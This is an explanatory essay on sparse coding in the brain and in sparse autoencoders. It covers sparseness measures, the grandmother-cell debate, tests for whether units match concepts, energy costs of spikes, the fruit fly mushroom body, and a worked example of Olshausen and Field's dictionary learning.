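# What sparse coding in brains shows about whether learned features match real concepts

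## What a sparse code is, and what it means for a unit to match a concept

Sparse coding represents information so that only a small share of the available units is active for any one input. A unit is a neuron in a brain or one of the numbers that an artificial neural network computes. Neuroscientists developed the idea for brains, and machine-learning researchers later adapted it into one of the main methods for finding out what an artificial network represents. In both fields, some units seem to stand for things people can name, such as a face or a place, but what it means for a unit to do so needs careful definition.

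Neurons signal with brief electrical impulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The neuron's tuning is how that rate depends on what the animal sees, hears or does. According to *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002), many neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, fire strongly only when a line or edge appears in one small part of the visual field and its orientation and width fall within a fairly narrow range.

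Observations like these led to a picture of the neuron as a feature detector that stays silent until its preferred pattern appears, but many neurons do not fit this picture. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 neurons in V1 of macaque monkeys and 394 in V4, a later visual area. They then built models of the neurons to estimate their responses to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons fired for very few images, but many others had a steady baseline rate that one visual feature raised and a different feature lowered. A low rate in these neurons is also informative, so a list of the images that excite them gives only half of their tuning.

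### Local, dense and sparse codes

The basic distinctions are easiest to see if every unit is either on or off. Suppose eight units represent four objects. Each digit below is a unit, and a 1 means the unit is active.

| Object | Local | Dense | Sparse, arbitrary | Sparse, by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 10000000 | 11010010 | 01000010 | 10001000 |
| yellow car | 01000000 | 01101001 | 00010001 | 01001000 |
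| red ball | 00100000 | 10011100 | 00010100 | 10000100 |
| yellow ball | 00010000 | 00110101 | 01001000 | 01000100 |

In a local code each object has its own unit, as each letter has its own key on a keyboard (Földiák's comparison). Such a code is easy to read, and a brain could attach a response to an object by strengthening a single connection. But eight units can represent only eight objects. The red car and the yellow car also share no active unit, so nothing learned about one carries over to the other.

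A dense code uses about half the units for every object. Eight units have 256 on-off patterns, and each added unit doubles that number. Of the 256 patterns, 70 have exactly four units on. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that a brain could never use up the capacity of a dense code. They add that anything reading the code has to read the whole population, and that the patterns for two objects shown together get mixed up. In the table, the red car and the yellow ball together switch on seven of the eight units.

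Sparse codes lie between local and dense codes. With two of eight units active, there are 28 possible patterns, and the number grows quickly with population size. A thousand units with ten active have more than 10²³. Some patterns share units, which lets learning generalise, but overlap is rare enough to keep most objects distinct.

The last two columns of the table show equally sparse codes, but only one is built from meaningful features. In the arbitrary code, unit 2 is active for the red car and the yellow ball, which have nothing in common. In the other, unit 1 is active for red objects, unit 2 for yellow objects, unit 5 for cars and unit 6 for balls. Földiák drew this same contrast. An arbitrary code lets a reader identify an object and little else, while a code built from meaningful features also shows how similar two objects are and in what respect. It can also represent new objects.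 If unit 3 is active for green objects, a green ball activates units 3 and 6 the first time it appears.

Giving each unit a meaning reduces the number of objects a code can represent. If each object activates two of eight units, there are 28 possible pairs, but only 16 if four units stand for colours and four for shapes, with one of each active. Such a code also can't distinguish a red car and a yellow ball shown together from a yellow car and a red ball, because both scenes activate the same four units. This is a simple example of what neuroscientists call the binding problem.

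We can't tell what units stand for by counting how many are active, but there is still a reason to expect some connection between sparseness and meaning. An image with millions of pixels has relatively few causes, namely the objects in the scene and their positions. Foldiak and Endres suggest that this is why searching for sparse components can be a useful heuristic for finding the causes. They add that sparseness is not in itself the goal of a code.

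### Lifetime and population sparseness

The word "sparse" covers two different measurements. Lifetime sparseness describes one unit across many inputs: how rarely does it fire? Population sparseness describes one input across many units: how few of them fire at once? Earlier experimental and modelling work treated the two as if they were interchangeable, as Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) noted. A common index serves for both. In the version that Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, used, it is

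S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N),

where r is the firing rate. For lifetime sparseness the means run over N moments or stimuli, and for population sparseness over N neurons. S is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 when a single value differs from zero.

Lifetime sparseness and population sparseness can differ. Suppose all eight units in a code fire for the first of eight images and stay silent for the rest. Each unit's lifetime sparseness is 1, the maximum, because it fires for only one image, but the population sparseness for that image is 0 because every unit is active. (The index is undefined for the other seven images, and Berkes and colleagues leave such moments out.) If instead one unit fires for every image and the other seven never fire, population sparseness is 1 for each image, but the lifetime sparseness of the only active unit is 0. According to Berkes and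 colleagues, average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness agree when the units are statistically independent, which real neurons are not.

A plain count of active units behaves differently, and the best-known measurement uses one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, imaged about a thousand V1 neurons in each of two awake macaques while showing them 2,250 natural images. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's peak. The average image drew strong responses from 0.49% of the neurons in one monkey and 0.42% in the other. The average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% and 0.41% of the images.

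The two averages must match because both count the same strong responses in the same table of neurons and images. The experiment did show how low the figure is, but even that depends on the threshold. A neuron that fires moderately for most images and very strongly for ten of them would count as extremely sparse. The result is therefore compatible with the many non-sparse V1 neurons that Karantzas and colleagues found with a different measure.

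### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Real activity is graded, so a sparse code also needs a rule for getting from the active units back to the input. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

x ≈ Da.

Here x is the input, a list of n numbers such as the brightness of n pixels. D is the dictionary, a table with n rows and m columns. Each column is a pattern called an atom. The list a holds m weights, nearly all zero, and an atom with zero weight adds nothing to the sum.

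If m is larger than n, the dictionary is overcomplete, and the same input can be described in many ways. Berkes and colleagues give a very small example with one input number and two atoms, x = a₁ + 1.3a₂. For x = 2, infinitely many pairs of weights fit exactly. If one weight must be zero, only two solutions remain, a₁ = 2 with a₂ = 0, and a₂ ≈ 1.54 with a₁ = 0. Sparsity removes nearly all of the ambiguity, but we still can't tell from the equation which atom actually produced the input.

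A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an artificial network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active hidden units, called latents. In the notation of *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), an encoder turns the activations r into latents a = σ(W_enc r + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function. A decoder then rebuilds r as W_dec a + b_dec, so W_dec corresponds to D. Researchers often call a latent a feature, especially once someone has interpreted it.

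### From the neuron doctrine to interpretable features

The dispute over whether single units carry meaning is much older than these tools. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington considered whether sensory signals might converge on one "pontifical" nerve cell, and decided in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different, specific pattern. The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who had worked on the same retina, recalled in *Pattern recognition and the responses of sensory neurons* (1969) that at first he did not believe much of their report. By 1969 he described the cells as performing "feature extraction", a term from pattern-recognition engineering.

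Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) turned such findings into a neuron doctrine of five "dogmas". One is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Another is that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names. Barlow held both, but the second claim, which is about meaning, does not follow from the first, which is about sparseness, as the two sparse columns in the table show.

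The more famous name for the second claim, "grandmother cells", began as a joke. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, Lettvin told of a fictional neurosurgeon who removed the cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to the grandmother cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the phrase never had a fixed scientific meaning. Nobody settled whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether her voice and the smell of her house should activate it as well as her face. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed "gnostic units" for faces and other familiar objects in 1967, and writers often treated the two ideas as one. Konorski, Lettvin and Barlow all assumed several or many neurons for each concept, not the single neuron that critics found easiest to ridicule.

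Researchers have never fully settled whether grandmother cells exist. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, lists Barlow among those who held that they do. Roy also lists others who vigorously opposed the idea, including some of the researchers who found concept cells, neurons in the human temporal lobe that respond to one person or place in many forms.

The same question has come up again for artificial networks. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that one neuron per concept cannot be the general rule there, because a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks therefore represent multiple concepts with shared neurons, which is called superposition, and sparse coding is a way of trying to separate them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill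 and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to extract readable concepts from such codes back to 1989. In one study it describes, people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse versions.

Researchers now claim that features can represent more than groups of words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that SAE features often describe general tendencies of a language model, such as distress or an awareness of being under evaluation, though they acknowledge that many features are "boring" and concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic has tried using SAE features to help assess a model's alignment before release.

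### Three tests for a match

A claim that a unit matches a real concept can mean at least three things, and it helps to give each a name.

A unit passes the response test if it responds to the concept selectively and in all its forms. A unit for dogs should respond to a dog seen from behind or drawn in a sketch, but not to wolves or sofas. No experiment can complete this test, because it would have to present every possible stimulus. Földiák adds that experimenters with limited time abandon neurons for which they find no effective stimulus, so the most selective neurons are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

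A unit passes the recovery test if any good learner would find the same unit. Theorists call this identifiability. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, distinguish a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a learner recovers the variables behind the data only up to a linear mixture. In the strong form, each unit follows exactly one variable, and only the order and scale of the units can vary. Suppose the variables are redness and size. One learner may have a unit for each, while another has a unit for redness plus size and a unit for redness minus size. Both hold the same information, and a later layer can compute the same sums from either, but the second learner has no unit for redness. Something like this happens in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual features can differ between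 independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

A unit passes the use test if something downstream uses it to represent the concept. Information can be present without being used. Hu and colleagues report that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Observation alone therefore cannot show that a unit passes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens to the model.

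Interventions can also mislead. When experimenters briefly silence one song area in zebra finches, singing breaks down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the area recover their song. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. Disrupted behavior is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses a unit to represent a concept, and the intervention has to produce the specific effect that the concept predicts.

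A unit can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a hypothetical network that sorts photographs into cars and balls might have a unit that is active for red things in any shade or light, and for nothing else. This unit passes the response test for "red". If cars and balls are equally often red, the later layers may not use the unit. Switching it off would then not change how the network sorts the photographs, so the unit would fail the use test. Retraining the network from different random starting weights might produce no red unit, only several units that mix redness with brightness. In that case, the original unit would also fail the recovery test.

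A second unit in the same network responds to round outlines. It passes the use test for "ball", because later layers use its activity as evidence of a ball and the network misses balls without it. It fails the response test, because it also responds to oranges and doesn't respond to a ball when a box hides half of it.

If every ball in the training photographs lay on grass, each retrained copy of the network might well develop the same grass unit, which would then pass the recovery test. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate the unit most could still label it "ball". Exposing the mistake would take a photograph from outside that collection, such as one of a ball on a pavement.

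## Why energy costs favour few active neurons, and why that does not give them meaning

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. If spikes account for much of that energy, keeping most neurons quiet saves a lot of it, whatever the neurons represent. Neuroscientists have used this argument to predict roughly how many neurons should be active at once, but their calculation doesn't specify which neurons should respond to what.

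### What a spike costs

A neuron at rest keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane. A spike lets some in as it travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre. When it reaches the synapses, the contacts with other neurons, it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter opens channels that let more sodium into the receiving neurons. Molecular pumps then use ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, to push the sodium back out.

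Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up this energy use for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. By their estimate, 47% of the energy goes to spikes, 34% to the effects of the transmitter in receiving neurons, and 13% to the resting potential, the voltage a silent neuron maintains. From these figures, they predicted that a brain should have at most 15% of its neurons active at the same time. Later authors sometimes treat this as a measurement. For instance, *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites it as an estimate of how many neurons are firing, but it is an upper limit that Attwell and Laughlin derived from a model.

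Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than rat neurons, so their spikes use more energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated that each human spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rat figure. Lennie then calculated how often neurons could fire on the cortex's energy supply. Human cortex consumes enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Cell maintenance and resting potentials use most of this, leaving about 13% for pumping back the ions that spikes let through. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is enough for 0.16 spikes per second each, or about one every six seconds.

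Some neurons fire much faster than that, so others have to stay quiet. If a strong signal means ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy budget allows 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, provided all the others are silent. The same energy would support about 1 in 31 neurons firing at five spikes per second. A percentage of "active" neurons therefore means little without a firing rate.

Lennie's figure of 0.16 spikes per second is sensitive to errors because it comes from subtracting several large, uncertain energy uses from another large number. Lennie assumed that ion pumps take half of the cortex's energy. If they take 40%, the sustainable rate drops to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they take 60%, it rises to 0.30. Lennie judged that no single error would have a large effect, but an eightfold drop seems large. Still, changing several assumptions at once so that spikes use less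 energy gave only 0.94 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental activity, so busy regions must draw on a shared supply. Glucose use in visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering display. Lennie used this increase to estimate that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons are active in strongly driven visual cortex, and thought the lower fraction more likely.

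Later measurements showed that spikes use less energy than Attwell and Laughlin had estimated. They had assumed, from work on the squid giant axon, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, but in mammalian cortical neurons the measured factor was 1.24. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) lowered the estimated share of signalling energy used by spikes from 47% to 21%. The estimated share for receptors in the receiving neurons rose to 50%, and the share for resting potentials to 20%.

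This does not seriously weaken the energy argument, because the currents in receiving neurons and the release and recycling of transmitter also result from spikes. Only maintaining the resting potential uses the same energy whether or not anything fires. On this count, the share of signalling energy that depends on spikes fell from 87% to 80%. At the average rate of four spikes per second that Howarth and colleagues assumed, one spike and its effects use about as much energy as keeping a neuron at rest for a second. Applying their correction to Lennie's human figures would raise the sustainable rate from 0.16 to about 0.23 spikes per second.

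### The most information for the energy

An energy budget limits how active neurons can be, but a brain might use energy more efficiently well below that limit. In *Energy-Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) asked how often a neuron should be active to carry the most information per unit of energy.

In their simplest case a neuron has two states in any short stretch of time, silent and active, and it is active with probability p. The most information it can carry is its entropy, measured in bits:

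H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 50%, and it is zero for a neuron that is always silent or always active. If silence costs 1 unit of energy and activity costs r units, the average cost is (1 − p) + rp, which equals 1 + (r − 1)p. The quantity to maximise is then

H(p) / [1 + (r − 1)p].

Setting its derivative to zero gives

[1 + (r − 1)p] log₂[(1 − p)/p] = (r − 1) H(p).

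When H(p) is written out in full, most of the terms cancel and leave log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)^r.

At this value of p the neuron carries −log₂(1 − p) bits per unit of energy. Solving the equation numerically gives the following values.

| Cost of activity relative to silence (r) | Most efficient p | Bits per unit of energy at that p | Bits per unit of energy at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
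| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.049 | 0.020 |

With r = 100, the sparse neuron delivers about 2.5 times as many bits per unit of energy as one that is active half the time. But it delivers only about 0.21 bits in each stretch of time, so a sparse code needs more neurons to carry the same information. Five sparse neurons together carry slightly more than one that is active half the time, and they use about 21.5 units of energy instead of 50.5.

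Neurons also use energy at rest, which limits how sparse an efficient code can be. If resting neurons used none, the best p would approach zero, and the ideal brain would have an enormous number of cells that almost never fired. But Howarth and colleagues estimated that the cerebellum's granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous, use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain the resting potential.

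In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry reached the same result for any number of activity levels. If level j requires energy E_j, the most efficient code uses that level with probability e^(−βE_j), where β makes these probabilities sum to 1. For two levels that require 1 and r units of energy, this means 1 − p = e^(−β) and p = e^(−βr), so again p = (1 − p)^r.

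They also explain when this is the wrong quantity to maximise. An animal surveying its surroundings at leisure can collect information at whatever rate uses the least energy per bit. A cheetah chasing a gazelle can't, because it needs a certain amount of information every second or it will starve. Its best code is the one that delivers the required rate with the least energy, and with a fixed number of neurons that code may have to be much less sparse. Their formula for a noiseless channel also fails when the channel is noisy, and the best code then has to be found numerically.

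The value of r for real neurons depends on what counts as active. By Lennie's figures, firing ten spikes in 200 milliseconds uses more than 100 times as much energy as resting for that long, which puts the most efficient share of active neurons at about 3%. If 3% of neurons in each working region fired that strongly, there would be enough energy for less than a tenth of the cortex to work at any one time. *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2017) applied Levy and Baxter's formula to single spikes in 20-millisecond windows. Across the range of resting energy use taken from experiments, the most efficient firing rate was between 1 and 8 spikes per second, which means 2% to 16% of neurons firing in each window.

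Efficiency also falls slowly on either side of the optimum. With r = 100, any p between 1% and 10% gives more than 80% of the maximum efficiency. So the theory predicts low activity but not a particular percentage, and measuring 2% would support it no more than measuring 8%.

### How sparse the visual cortex is

Recordings from visual cortex broadly agree with this prediction. Vinje and Gallant's *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* reports recordings from V1 neurons in awake macaques that viewed natural scenes or stimuli imitating natural viewing. A V1 neuron has a classical receptive field, the small patch of the visual field where a stimulus on its own can make it fire. When the stimulus also covered the area around this patch, the neurons became more selective, their activity became sparser, and pairs of neurons responded much less alike. An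 experiment that stimulates only each neuron's classical receptive field will therefore make the cortex look less sparse than it is in ordinary vision.

Lennie's 1 in 312 measures something different from the half a percent of V1 neurons that Tang and colleagues found responding strongly to an average image, although the two numbers are close. Lennie's figure is an average over the entire cortex, and for strongly driven visual cortex Lennie expected between 1.6% and 4%. Tang and colleagues imaged only the superficial layers of V1, and their figure depends on the threshold they chose.

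Low activity does not show that the cortex is trying to be sparse, because nobody knows how active it would be otherwise. Berkes, White and Fiser therefore looked at how sparseness changes. If visual cortex learns a code that maximises sparseness, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains experience. They found the opposite in ferrets watching natural movies: V1 activity became less sparse as the animals matured. In rats, activity was sparser under anaesthesia than in the awake state, which is odd if sparseness is a goal of the working cortex. (It also complicates the reading of work such as *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, whose main recordings came from anaesthetised mice.)

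Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) answered in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that models built to learn sparse codes can show the same decline. Their model, SAILnet, has 250 spiking units that receive image pixels and inhibit one another. Each unit slowly adjusts its firing threshold until its average rate reaches a preset target. In one simulation, the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so its units initially fired below the target rate, and sparseness fell as it learned. Sparseness rose in another simulation that started with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both networks ended up about equally sparse and matched 250 receptive fields from macaque V1 equally well.

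The result also held in SparseNet, an older and simpler model than SAILnet. Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the size of the random features it started with. Small initial features can rebuild an image only with large activities, which the model penalises, so it switches many units off. As these features grew during learning, activity spread over more units and sparseness fell. When the initial features were large, sparseness rose during learning.

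This is a good answer to the claim that the ferret data rule out sparse coding. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because if sparseness can rise or fall depending on where a network starts, neither trend is evidence for the theory. SAILnet cannot explain why V1 is as sparse as it is, since Zylberberg and DeWeese chose the target firing rate. Another difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that V1 neurons in the ferrets became more correlated with age, while sparse coding models tend to reduce correlations.

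Sparse activity can also arise without an energy cost. Bricken and colleagues trained networks to rebuild clean images from versions with random noise added, without penalising activity. The more noise they added, the fewer units responded to any one image. Noise has no effect on a unit well below its threshold, so a network makes smaller errors if most units stay off until something clearly activates them. Many of the units developed receptive fields like those in the visual system. A brain made of unreliable parts might therefore have sparse activity even if spikes used no energy.

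### Why the saving does not depend on meaning

Levy and Baxter's calculation includes only how often a neuron is active and how much energy that uses, and nothing about the world outside the neuron. Balasubramanian and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of what information an animal should send.

For example, the two sparse codes in the earlier table of cars and balls use the same amount of energy and carry the same information, but only one has a unit for red.

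The most efficient code has statistically independent units, because correlated units waste capacity. But this does not force each unit to represent one cause, even when the causes of the input are themselves independent. Suppose three independent causes, A, B and C, are equally rare, and units 1, 2 and 3 respond to A, B and C respectively. Now swap two patterns, so that A and B together activate units 1 and 3, while A and C together activate units 1 and 2. The code uses the same energy, because both patterns still have two active units. The units are still independent, because the two situations are equally common, and every situation still has its own pattern. But unit 2 now responds when B occurs alone and when A and C occur without B, but not when A and B occur without C.

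A reader that adds up a fixed contribution from each active unit could not decode the altered code. This is a good reason for a brain to avoid that code, but it concerns how other neurons read the code rather than how much energy the code uses.

Saving energy can even favour units that combine several variables. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes by how well they withstand noise for the energy they use. For example, shapes might be square or triangular, and red or blue. A pure code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so every stimulus activates two of its four units. A mixed code has one unit for each combination, such as "red square", so every stimulus activates one of four.

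Noise is most likely to confuse the stimuli whose patterns are closest together. A red square and a blue square differ in exactly two units in either code, but the pure code uses twice as much energy. If both codes use the same energy, the squared distance between the two patterns is twice as large in the mixed code. In general, when stimuli have K features and each unit responds to a combination of O of them, the squared distance between the closest patterns, divided by the energy, is 2O/K, so more mixing is always better by this measure. Johnston and colleagues found that in many cases mixed codes produced errors orders of magnitude less often than pure codes with the same number of spikes.

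This advantage of mixed codes requires more neurons. With six features that can each take ten values, a pure code needs 60 units and a fully mixed code needs a million, all of which use energy even when silent. So the best amount of mixing depends on how much energy silent neurons use, and saving energy doesn't by itself produce units with one meaning each. Recent proofs derive such units in some cases, but they also require that firing rates cannot be negative.

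A brain can also save energy without silencing neurons. Sacramento, Wichert and van Rossum (2015), in *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules*, point out that the number of active synapses is the product of how active the neurons are and how many synapses they have, so removing synapses also saves energy. They simulated a neuron whose learning rule weakened synapses more readily than it strengthened them. The neuron ended with far more synapses at zero strength than one with a balanced rule, and stored only slightly less information.

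### The mushroom body of the fruit fly

The fruit fly has a sparse code for smell whose units have no obvious meaning. Odour signals enter the fly's brain through about 50 channels, each collecting signals from one type of smell receptor. On each side of the brain, these channels connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, which are neurons in a structure called the mushroom body.

In *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2013), Caron, Ruta and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells. A typical cell received about seven inputs. Some olfactory channels contributed more often than others, but the combinations otherwise looked random. Channels that connected to the same cell did not tend to detect similar odours or share a developmental origin.

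There are almost 100 million ways to choose seven channels out of 50. If all were equally likely, probably no Kenyon cell in one fly would have the same inputs as any Kenyon cell in another. Kenyon cells therefore fail the recovery test across flies, even though every fly solves the same problem with the same kind of circuit.

Inhibition keeps the code sparse. Each mushroom body has one large neuron, called APL, that Kenyon cells excite and that inhibits all of them. The more Kenyon cells respond to an odour, the more strongly APL suppresses them, so only around 5% to 10% end up responding. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, disrupted this loop. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odour, and the patterns for different odours overlapped more. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar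 odours apart, but not similar ones. Sparseness helps the fly by keeping one memory from interfering with another, and it can do this whatever the individual cells respond to.

An odour gains its meaning one step later, where the 2,000 Kenyon cells converge on 34 output neurons. Some of these promote approach and others avoidance. If a fly receives an electric shock while it smells an odour, the shock activates neurons that release dopamine. The dopamine weakens the synapses between the Kenyon cells active at that moment and output neurons that promote approach. When the odour returns, mostly the same Kenyon cells respond, but they drive approach less strongly, and the fly tends to turn away.

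*Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons* (Hige et al., 2015) reports signs of such learning in the output neurons. Anatomists can identify the same output neuron in every fly. Its responses to odours differed greatly between flies but were nearly identical on the two sides of one fly's brain. The differences between flies depended on a gene needed for learning.

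Random wiring preserves some information about how odours relate to one another. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) turned the circuit into a method for searching large collections of data. The algorithm sends an input through sparse random connections to a much larger set of units and uses the most active 5% as a tag. Similar inputs receive similar tags. On standard collections of images and word vectors, the tags found an item's nearest neighbours more accurately than a conventional method with tags of the same length. The overlap between two patterns of Kenyon cells can therefore show that two odours are alike, even though no single cell stands for what they have in common.

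Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, used a similar random code as a baseline for codes that networks had learned from data. The random code had exactly as many active units as the learned codes, so counting active units could not have distinguished them. The same problem arises for sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also trained on networks with random weights.

More complete maps of the fly's brain have since shown that the wiring is not entirely random. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) traced the connections through electron microscope images of a whole brain. Channels that respond mainly to food odours connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. In simulations, the real wiring distinguished odours less well than random wiring did, except when all the signals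 came through those food channels. The real wiring may help the fly tell food odours apart while making it worse at telling odours apart in general.

Even so, a Kenyon cell with several food inputs is not necessarily a food detector, since its other inputs can come from anywhere. The bias also seems to have little to do with sparseness. The axons of the food channels branch close to one another, so a Kenyon cell that reaches into that area is likely to connect to several of them. APL could keep the code just as sparse if those axons branched somewhere else.

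## How a sparse dictionary is learned from natural images

The fly's Kenyon cells take most of their inputs at random. In the best-known model of sparse coding in vision, the units instead learn their patterns from photographs, and the patterns resemble those that make neurons in V1 fire. Sparse autoencoders take their basic equation from this model but apply it to a neural network's activations instead of photographs.

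### The images and the cost

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field started with ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs first, because coarse patterns account for most of the variation in brightness and would otherwise have dominated the errors. They then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and described each patch as a weighted sum of 192 atoms. The dictionary had fewer atoms than the 256 pixels in a patch, so it was not overcomplete by that count, although the method allows overcomplete dictionaries. Olshausen and Field later examined these in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

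The learning algorithm tries to make this cost small:

E = ½ Σ (patch − reconstruction)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first sum runs over pixels and measures how poorly the weighted atoms reproduce the patch. The second runs over the coefficients aᵢ, which represent the units' activities, and λ sets the weight of this activity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties and got similar results. The absolute value is the simplest. The factor of one half only simplifies the algebra.

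Learning alternates between a fast step and a slow one. The fast step, inference, keeps the atoms fixed and finds the best coefficients for one patch. The slow step keeps those coefficients fixed and changes the atoms a little.

### One patch worked by hand

Suppose each patch is only 4 by 4 pixels and the dictionary has two atoms, a vertical line and a horizontal line. The patch to encode is a vertical line with a bend at the bottom.

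| Row | Patch | Vertical atom | Horizontal atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 ½ 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 ½ 0 0 | ½ ½ ½ ½ |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 ½ 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 ½ 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

The overlap of two patterns is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. The patch overlaps the vertical atom by 1.5 and the horizontal atom by 0.5. The two atoms share one pixel, so they overlap each other by 0.25, and each overlaps itself by 1.

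During inference, each coefficient changes at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − λ sign(aᵢ),

where bᵢ is the overlap of atom i with the patch and Cᵢⱼ is its overlap with atom j. The middle term makes active units inhibit units with similar atoms. The last term pulls every coefficient towards zero, and a coefficient stays at zero unless the other two terms together push it by more than λ.

Let the penalty λ be 0.2 and start both coefficients at zero. Both begin to rise, the vertical one at a rate of 1.3 and the horizontal one at 0.3. As the vertical unit becomes more active, it inhibits the horizontal unit by a quarter of its activity. The vertical coefficient settles at 1.3, which reduces the horizontal unit's input to 0.5 − 0.325 = 0.175. This is less than λ, so the horizontal coefficient falls back to zero. Without the penalty, the best fit would be 1.47 for the vertical atom and 0.13 for the horizontal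 one, even though the patch contains no horizontal line.

Now the atoms change. The reconstruction has a brightness of 0.65 in all four pixels of the second column. It is therefore too dark by 0.35 in the top three, too bright by 0.65 in the bottom one, and too dark by 1 at the bend. The learning rule adds to each atom

η × aᵢ × error,

averaged over many patches, where η is a small step size. With η = 0.1 and this patch alone, the top three pixels of the vertical atom rise from 0.50 to about 0.55. The bottom pixel falls to 0.42, and the pixel at the bend rises from 0 to 0.13. The atom has started to bend. If lines in the training images bent left as often as right, these changes would cancel out and the atom would stay straight.

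The horizontal atom doesn't change, because its coefficient is zero. Perrinet (2019), in *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, calls this kind of rule Hebbian, meaning that a connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Here, one of the two factors is the remaining error rather than the raw input. Olshausen and Field note that a network with local connections could carry out both steps. But the error at a pixel depends on every active atom, so other cells would have to compute the reconstruction and send the error back.

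The algorithm also adjusted the size of each atom to keep all coefficients equally variable, a simple form of homeostasis. Without a control like this, an atom could double in size while its coefficient halved, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### How well the learned atoms match visual cortex

The atoms began as random patterns and stabilized after about 400,000 patches. Most then looked like short edges or stripes, each in a small part of the patch, with one orientation and one width. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and widths. The coefficients were sparser than with the random atoms, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the variation in the images.

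Photographs have no known set of true atoms, so Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images built from known parts. The parts were single pixels in one test, stripes across the whole image in another, and overlapping striped patches in a third. The algorithm recovered the parts each time, so it passed the recovery test. But the conditions were favourable, because the images really were sums of a few parts. In a photograph, a near object hides what is behind it instead of adding to it.

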